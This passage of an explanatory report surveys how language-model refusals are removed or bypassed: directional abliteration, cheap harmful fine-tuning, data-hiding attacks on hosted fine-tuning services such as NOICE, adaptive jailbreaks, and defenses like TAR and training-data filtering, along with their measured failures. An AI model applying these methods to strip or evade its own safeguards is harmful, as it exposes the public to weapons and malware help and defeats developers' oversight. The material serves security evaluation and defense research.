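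The edit's success depended partly on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The edited Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4 percent of test requests with its default system prompt and 62.9 percent without it. Someone running their own copy can leave the prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one for open weights.

### Newer models lose their refusals unevenly

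Later research found a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 groups of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks beyond the model's ability, and found that each had its own direction. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This is probably because different refusals share a common core, with additional features for each kind.

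Researchers also disagree about where in a model refusal is located. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, using two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one pair, copying the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on three test sets. Copying the attention weights, which move information between tokens, restored only 5, 2 and 10. Within the feed-forward weights, layers 8 to 11 were consistently the most useful place to start.

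In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) studied 24 models, the largest with a trillion parameters, and found that refusal was spread widely across layers. Editing only the layers with the strongest refusal signal missed much of it. Refusal was especially spread out in very large models that send each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks. The apparent conflict with Zong and colleagues' findings may arise because Zong and colleagues looked for weights that are enough to install refusals, while Hadetskyi and colleagues looked for edits that are enough to remove them.

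The models in the second study also differed greatly in how many refusals they lost, and size did not explain the differences. Qwen3-8B lost 38.9 percentage points, while the larger Qwen3-14B lost only 1.4. Hadetskyi and colleagues consider the training method the best predictor. They report losses of around 30 points for models trained with direct preference optimization and 5 to 8 points for those trained with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. But they list both of these Qwen models under GRPO, so the method alone does not reliably predict how much an individual model will lose. Mistral-Large lost nothing in their tests, although they note that other tools can remove its refusals.

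The training method affects how refusal works inside a model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in three ways. Adding written reasoning to the examples produced a distinct internal pattern in all three models. A form of preference training gave the best resistance to jailbreaks. With it, attacks on Gemma succeeded 3.4 percent of the time on one test set, compared with 44.2 percent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But the resulting model also refused 31.6 percent of harmless requests on another test. No method produced a model that kept its general ability, refused without depending on a few fragile components, and could be corrected by developers with small edits. Nguyen and colleagues caution against relying on such training for security-critical uses.

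If developers are getting better at protecting refusals, newer models' refusals should be harder to remove. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on older and newer releases from the same model families. Young gave each editing method the same search budget and used an automatic judge to count refusals on 972 harmful prompts. The table compares a refined version of the directional edit with a newer method that searches for weight changes without assuming that refusal follows a direction.

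| Model | Refusals before editing | After a directional edit | After an optimized edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (older) | 76.8% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (newer) | 89.9% | 14.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B (older) | 88.3% | 45.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B (newer) | 89.3% | 40.4% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B (older) | 83.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (newer) | 84.1% | 65.0% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 (older) | 55.7% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
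| Mistral-Small-3.2 (newer) | 73.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

An evaluator who had tried only the directional edit on Olmo would have reported a large improvement, but the other method removes most of that apparent gain. Young also found an altered copy of Olmo-3.1-32B already online that refused 0.7 percent of the prompts, and one of Qwen3.8-27B that refused 1.4 percent. On average, their scores on ability tests stayed within one percentage point of the originals. Young ran each method only once on each of the large models, and repeated runs on smaller ones varied considerably, so the modest differences in the table mean little. The public copies are stronger evidence because they set an upper limit on the effort removal takes.

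### From ten examples to thousands of altered models

Researchers had shown that fine-tuning could undo refusals before anyone identified a refusal direction. In 2023 a team led by Qi reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that they had undone the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. The same year Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics processor and less than $200 to undo the safety training of Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Qi's team also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals, so a customer could damage the safeguard by accident.

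Researchers responded by proposing dozens of defenses, but tested them against different attacks and with different measures. A group led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, built a common test called *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *TamperBench* applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Two used harmless training data, to represent accidental damage. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful data in different ways, such as training in other languages or teaching the model to obey a particular jailbreak. The ninth altered the model's activations while it ran.

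The benchmark scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. For every combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings. They kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge exam, by more than a tenth. An attack can damage a model so badly that its harmful answers are useless. Without the limit, the most harmful setting for Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy from 59 to 18 percent.

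Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Teaching a model to obey a jailbreak was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as effective. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, but by less.

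Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B whose makers added defenses, including some forms of tamper-resistant training. Under malicious attacks, one of them averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended model. Another's worst score was 0.12 lower, but that model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was only about 18 percent before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model.

All 21 models in the study were small by 2026 standards, although the University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes them as leading ones. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two larger models, and size offered no protection. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples gave harmfulness scores of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B, both higher than the scores for the 8-billion-parameter versions after the same type of attack.

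Hadetskyi and colleagues extended the evidence to Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They work for Cracken AI, a security company, and wanted a model that would help with authorized hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. On their own test prompts, their edits reduced cybersecurity refusals from 100 to 7 percent. The edited model still refused all requests for explicit content and 75 percent of those about violence, but only 44 percent of those about violating privacy. On prompts from public test sets, cybersecurity refusals fell less, from 88 to 51 percent, and refusals about chemical and biological harm fell from 100 to 88 percent.

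The gap between the two sets probably arose because the edited model complied most readily with prompts like those the team had used to find the direction. The team also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which doesn't show that the other answers were useful. The models kept most of their general knowledge, and the largest drop on MMLU among all 24 was 2.8 percentage points. Selective editing makes a model of uncertain origin harder to check, because a high overall refusal rate can hide one category in which the model refuses almost nothing.

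A nonspecialist can now remove a model's refusals, which until recently required a research team. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety research group, tested Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, a journalist removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered requests about lethal doses of biological agents and produced working malware. The test was a demonstration, not a measured experiment. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

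Most people who want such a model don't need to alter one themselves. Weidmann told the newspaper that users had made more than 3,500 altered models with Heretic, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The download count does not show how many people used the models or for what purpose. A startup named Abliteration has built a business on the technique. SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that on August 31, 2026, the company announced a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with the refusals removed, and offered it for offensive cybersecurity work and testing. The company still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm, so the seller now decides what the model refuses.

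### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

A provider that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers has more control, because it can screen their training examples. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used openly harmful examples, which a filter can look for. Attackers have therefore tried to make their data look harmless. Hossain and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One mixes a small share of harmful examples into ordinary data, and the other hides the harmful behavior until a particular trigger appears.

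Murphy, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI tested this kind of attack on commercial services in 2025. They reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that, after fine-tuning, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fully complied with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Earlier attacks had often removed refusals only partly or made the answers worse, but these models gave detailed, high-quality answers.

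Another 2025 study, *No, of Course I Can!* by Kazdan and colleagues, exploited the shallow pattern that Qi and colleagues had described. Many attacks with harmless-looking data work by changing the first few tokens of a reply. A provider can counter them by having the original safety-trained model write those tokens before the fine-tuned one takes over. The study's attack, NOICE, was designed to get around this defense. It used only harmless requests as training data and taught the model to open with a refusal and then answer anyway. The model did the same with harmful requests, and the attack succeeded 57 percent of the time against GPT-4o. It cost about $85 in credits, and OpenAI paid a $2,000 bounty for the report.

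Filters that judge training examples one at a time, however accurately, cannot stop attacks in which each example is harmless on its own. Davies, Winsor and colleagues built such attacks in 2025. They put the harmful information in the pattern across examples, such as which of several equally innocent phrasings appeared. Their tests on OpenAI's service recovered answers to harmful multiple-choice questions, which is a narrower ability than writing detailed instructions.

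The provider still has options that it would lose by publishing the weights. It can limit how far training moves the probabilities of a reply's first tokens, which reduced the damage from fine-tuning attacks in experiments by Qi and colleagues. It can also close a customer's account and run a safety classifier on every reply. If the classifier is a separate model, the customer's training data cannot alter it. The model's refusals should count for little as a security control against a customer who can fine-tune it, unless the provider has attacked its own service and measured how the resulting models behave. Tests of the original model don't show how it will behave after such an attack.

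### How much time hosted refusals buy

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can remove its refusals as easily as someone with an open-weight model can. Protection against this attacker depends on how well the company guards the weights.

Attackers may not need to steal anything if an open-weight model can give them the same help. Refusals on a hosted model then help roughly until a comparable open-weight model appears, plus the short time it takes someone to remove that model's refusals. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cybersecurity ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight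 models it had evaluated, but added that such safeguards "can be circumvented when self-hosted".

Other estimates are close to these. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In December Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These are averages, and the particular ability an attacker needs may reach open-weight models earlier or later.

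In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at building cyberattacks. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives results from a test of building complete attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

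Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in emphasizing the risks of open models. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's own tests also ranked GLM-5.3 highly, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at developing attacks on real flaws. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, which did not work on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards altogether at about $1,200, which is more than Arditi and colleagues spent on a 70-billion-parameter model but still little for a criminal group.

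According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers who release a model's weights also permanently lose the ability to withdraw the model, control who uses it, or improve its safeguards as weaknesses emerge.

A dangerous ability does not always lead quickly to visible harm. According to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time to detect an attack, trace it to a particular model and announce the finding. Practical obstacles may also delay misuse. For example, the files for Kimi K2 take up more than 1.1 terabytes, so running it requires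 expensive equipment. An attacker can avoid this by renting an altered model from a company.

A delay of three to seven months is most useful when defenders can act during it. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and attackers who later obtained GLM-5.3 could not exploit the ones the partners had repaired. Instructions for making a poison, however, still work after such a delay. If a hosted model refuses to give them and an altered open-weight model provides them half a year later, the refusal has delayed the harm without giving anyone an obvious way to prevent it.

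## Whether a safeguard can survive changes to the weights

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot stop people from changing them, but they can try to make the changes less useful. Some researchers train models to withstand tampering, but this training has repeatedly failed when outsiders tested it. Others keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less of it. Attackers have found it harder to restore this missing knowledge than to undo training against tampering. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it removed the refusals itself and measured what the model could then do.

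### Training against simulated attackers

One prominent method is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well as it is. TAR adjusts them so that the model would still behave well after an attack. In each round, the procedure runs a short fine-tuning attack, measures how dangerous the resulting model is, and changes the original weights to make such attacks less successful. The aim is to minimize

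λ₁ · E[L_attacked(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for an average over different attacks. L_attacked is low if the attacked model is still safe, and L_keep is low if the original model still handles harmless text well. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals.

The choice of L_attacked mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for raising the attacker's loss, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They then rewarded the attacked model for being uncertain about the next token, which disrupted the simulated attacks throughout.

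"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" used TAR to suppress weapons-related knowledge in Llama 3 8B. The table gives the results for biology, where random guessing would score 25 percent. LLMU and RMU are earlier methods for making a model forget. The figures after tampering are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Defense | Weapons-related biology before tampering | Weapons-related biology after tampering | Unrelated subjects before tampering |
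|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR clearly did best after tampering, but it also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards. It did much less to protect refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the average attack success rate was 63.9 percent with TAR and 72.5 percent with ordinary refusal training.

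### Small changes that defeat the defenses

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and thanks Qi and four coauthors for discussions.

Qi and colleagues tested TAR and another defense, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material toward random noise. The RepNoise paper had reported that the defended model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with the same model, code and data, but shuffled the training examples, which the original code had not done. Trying a few random orders was enough to make RepNoise fail, and randomness alone could also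 defeat TAR. Other minor changes, such as reformatting the test prompts, also altered the results drastically.

They compare a good security claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim of "5,000 steps" specifies the time but not the tools, and someone with a copy of the weights can use any tool.

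Some of those tools require no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested abliteration and a fixed prefill of a few agreeable words against TAR and SEAM. SEAM is a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, abliteration raised the attack success rate from 2 to 73 percent against SEAM and from 5 to 26 percent against TAR. Prefilling alone raised each rate by only four percentage points.

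These figures count an attack as successful if any of 96 different edits produced a harmful answer. That is a fair measure for an attacker who can try them all, but it overstates what one edit can do. A single edit, chosen in advance using other prompts, succeeded 58 percent of the time against SEAM and 6 percent of the time against TAR.

TAR did worse in another of the paper's experiments, where abliteration succeeded against it 83 percent of the time on the same test set and with the same base model. The TAR model in the first experiment had also lost a good deal of general ability, scoring 47.4 percent on the MMLU knowledge exam, compared with 68.0 percent for the undefended model. But Kuo and colleagues trained their own copies to protect refusals, which even TAR's creators had found difficult, and simulated shorter attacks than TAR's creators had. Their results are therefore stronger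 evidence against tamper-resistant refusals than against TAR's suppression of knowledge.

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a remedy that simulates abliteration during training. Combined with TAR, it lowered the success rate from 99 to 67 percent for abliteration and from 77 to 43 percent for fine-tuning. An attacker who fails with one method can still switch to the other. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people running their own copy can manipulate prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

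Developers of these defenses often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, March 2026), a review of the field, puts the best result confirmed by outside testers at only several hundred training steps. This is consistent with TamperBench, where the defended models did little better than the undefended one. Resistance to several hundred steps may prevent someone from removing a safeguard by accident, but it would hardly delay a deliberate attacker.

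### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning mostly uncovers knowledge already in a model, a developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. Researchers from EleutherAI (a nonprofit AI laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered weapons-related biology out of the training data, using fairly harmless scientific knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

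A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document that contained at least two of these terms was flagged. The strictest filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4 percent of the main training data and 9.4 percent of the data for a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and removed about 5 percent of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

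Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. On the standard questions about weapons-related biology, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

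The team then fine-tuned the models on the same kind of documents it had filtered out, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing post-training defenses. The filtered models also showed no loss on tests of unrelated subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

The protection failed when the prompt supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this at first, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

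How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper may have little need for a model to read it. Casper and colleagues are less reassured. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the knowledge would still be a less useful assistant. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

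The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* quotes Casper as saying that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *Deep Ignorance* is more careful, conceding that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. It suggests that good training data would be the real obstacle, because the study's documents and exam questions cost over $200,000 to create. The people who built the filtered models also ran the attacks on them, and after what happened to TAR, an independent attack would be much stronger evidence.

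Filtering out only some of the training data on a subject may have no effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. A model can probably still learn a fact that appears half as often in its training data. Filtering may also work better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

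### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with the larger gpt-oss model, in a procedure called malicious fine-tuning. The assumed attacker had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. OpenAI then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

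For biology, the model trained on a mix of scientific datasets with access to a web browser. In one dataset, it had to find errors that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols. On a test requiring long answers about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model surpassed OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

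For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles with a command line and a browser. The model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested it on five simulated computer networks, where every model failed every time unless it received hints.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger precautions. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, did worse on the other three, and never beat it in cybersecurity. OpenAI reasoned that even a maliciously trained gpt-oss would stay below "High". It added that on most of the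 biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. These results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The argument depends on how far below the threshold o3 was. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, the altered model matched o3 on average. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release under a nondisclosure agreement. It noted that o3 was close to the threshold and had already beaten experts on three of four biology tests. o3 had not beaten experts on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the argument depends heavily on that result.

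METR asked for clear criteria for "High", and OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not disclose them. The review led to improvements, including a corrected version of ProtocolQA, and OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. But METR had no mandate to judge whether releasing the model was wise.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing a new model with those already available. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single one appearing to add much risk.

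### Few developers report such a test

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Their review came out before GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Outsiders have since measured what GLM-5.3 can do in cyberattacks, but only after the weights were public, too late to affect the decision to release them.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues built *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) to make such tests easier for developers to run. They compared the dangerous abilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, with and without safeguards. The difference grew with model size, so testing only the version with its safeguards intact is most misleading for the largest models. The UK AI Security Institute also favors giving auditors full access to open-weight systems, because auditors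 who see only a model's inputs and outputs cannot assess the effects of changing it.

### Missing ability and trained unwillingness

Before any malicious training, gpt-oss scored zero on the biological threat questions because it refused to answer them, and zero on the simulated networks because it lacked the ability. Further training raised the first score above expert level and left the second at zero. Someone assessing an open-weight model should therefore still give credit after release for a zero caused by inability, but almost none for a zero caused by refusal, except against people who will use the model unaltered.

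An attacker needs very little data to undo a model's refusals, because the model can already produce the forbidden answer. Ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the model never learned the relevant knowledge, the attacker has to supply it, and in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments more than 24,000 documents were not enough. But O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose makers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. This is probably because willingness to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model can acquire it without the filtered material.

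Training on harmless text can help an assessor tell whether a safeguard keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model or only suppresses it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. The protection that circuit breaking provided quickly disappeared, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the subject than before. Since the articles could hardly have taught the missing biology, the models with circuit breaking must have had it all along.

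Credit for a missing ability should also expire. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the computing for the 10,000-step attack cost about $200. It assumes that better hardware and algorithms together divide the cost of a given result by 4.2 each year, or by about 74 over three years. On that assumption, a safeguard that should still cost $10,000 to defeat in three years must cost about $740,000 to defeat now. If only hardware improves, dividing the cost by 1.4 each year, the figure is about $27,000. These are rough extrapolations and leave out the cost of data, but published weights remain available while attacks on them get cheaper. A worst-case test from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do with the same model in 2028.

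## When the attacker can only send prompts

The case for counting safety training as a security control is strongest when attackers can only send prompts, because they cannot retrain a hosted model or edit out its refusals, and the provider can record everything they try. How much credit the training deserves depends on how often attacks succeed, how much work a reliable attack takes, and how much of the system's resistance comes from training rather than from the safety classifiers around it.

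### What a success rate tells a buyer

The usual measure is the attack success rate, an average over many attempts, but an attacker may need only one success. At a 1 percent rate, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and about a 95 percent chance in 300.

The same arithmetic limits what testers can establish. Suppose 300 attacks on a model all fail. If the true success rate is q, the probability of this result is

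(1 − q)³⁰⁰

which is about 5 percent when q is 1 percent. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, but a rate just under that remains plausible. For n failures and no successes, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million failures. A model could pass all 300 tests and still be more likely than not to give a forbidden answer to someone who tries 100 times.

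Real attempts are rarely independent. If one request in 100 always gets through and the others never do, the average is still 1 percent, but repeating a failed request achieves nothing. Attackers who learn from refusals do better on later attempts. The limit of 3/n also assumes that the trials are representative of what attackers will do, which is hard to ensure because attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

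### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defense on a fixed list of attacks that worked against earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. It used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defense being tested. Software proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to improve the next prompt. More than 500 people also competed to find attacks by hand.

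The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. Some of these defenses train the model itself, such as MetaSecAlign, which teaches it to resist injected instructions. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time. Circuit breaking failed on every HarmBench request. Separate filters did little better, with attacks succeeding more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent against the fourth. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time.

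These results don't show what an attack would cost in practice, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defense could fail. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, they let the attacker see the filter's confidence score. A buyer who accepts Vassilev's economic standard still needs to know what an attack would cost, but a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that the cost is high.

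Nasr and colleagues point to a precedent in image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Only training that kept generating new attacks produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. OpenAI has used automated attackers to produce training data for its language models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the trained model alone, without the classifiers used in production. The test used a fixed set of prompts that other models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data.

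| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol: attacks refused | GPT-6 Astra: attacks refused | Astra: chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 17% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 16% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 42% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 59% |

The last column follows from the refusal rates, assuming someone picks ten prompts at random and the prompts' results are independent. The comparison between the two models favors Astra because the prompts were written to defeat its predecessors. But the improvement is too large to dismiss, especially since half the prompts came from an unfamiliar attacker.

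OpenAI also used attackers that changed their approach over several turns of conversation. When an attacker had n attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This reflects the risk from a persistent attacker better than an average success rate does. Astra again improved on earlier models, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

### Hours of expert work

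Red teams can also measure how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to comply with a whole class of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found one in every system it has tested. Its jailbreaks obtained information nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give, so an attacker who finds such a method loses little accuracy by using it.

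In two tests, AISI tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse on leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. On the first system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the cost of a universal jailbreak rose from about $33 to $1,400. That cost wouldn't stop an organized group, but AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert.

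A good result for one system or subject is weak evidence about others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI also found large differences between recent models from different companies in how well they resist jailbreaks for biological misuse. It attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defenses. Across models, scores on a difficult science exam explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack, so buyers can't assume that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak.

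The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team more recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier seven-hour test concerned biology, which companies have defended more heavily, so the shorter time here doesn't show that progress has stalled.

Davies calls expert time a rough metric. For example, it leaves out computing power, which can replace some of the expert's work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A measurement in expert hours may therefore become outdated when someone automates the search for jailbreaks.

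Neither a success rate nor a number of hours shows how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. Soon after Claude Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with its partners that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Its four measures include how much capability an attacker gains and how broad the gain is, as SecurityBrief UK reports. A buyer can use such a scale to distinguish a method that produces one rude or trivial answer from one that helps with a whole field of dangerous work. The scale also makes reports of failed searches more precise. For example, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether less serious ones exist.

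### Public jailbreaks on Chinese and American models

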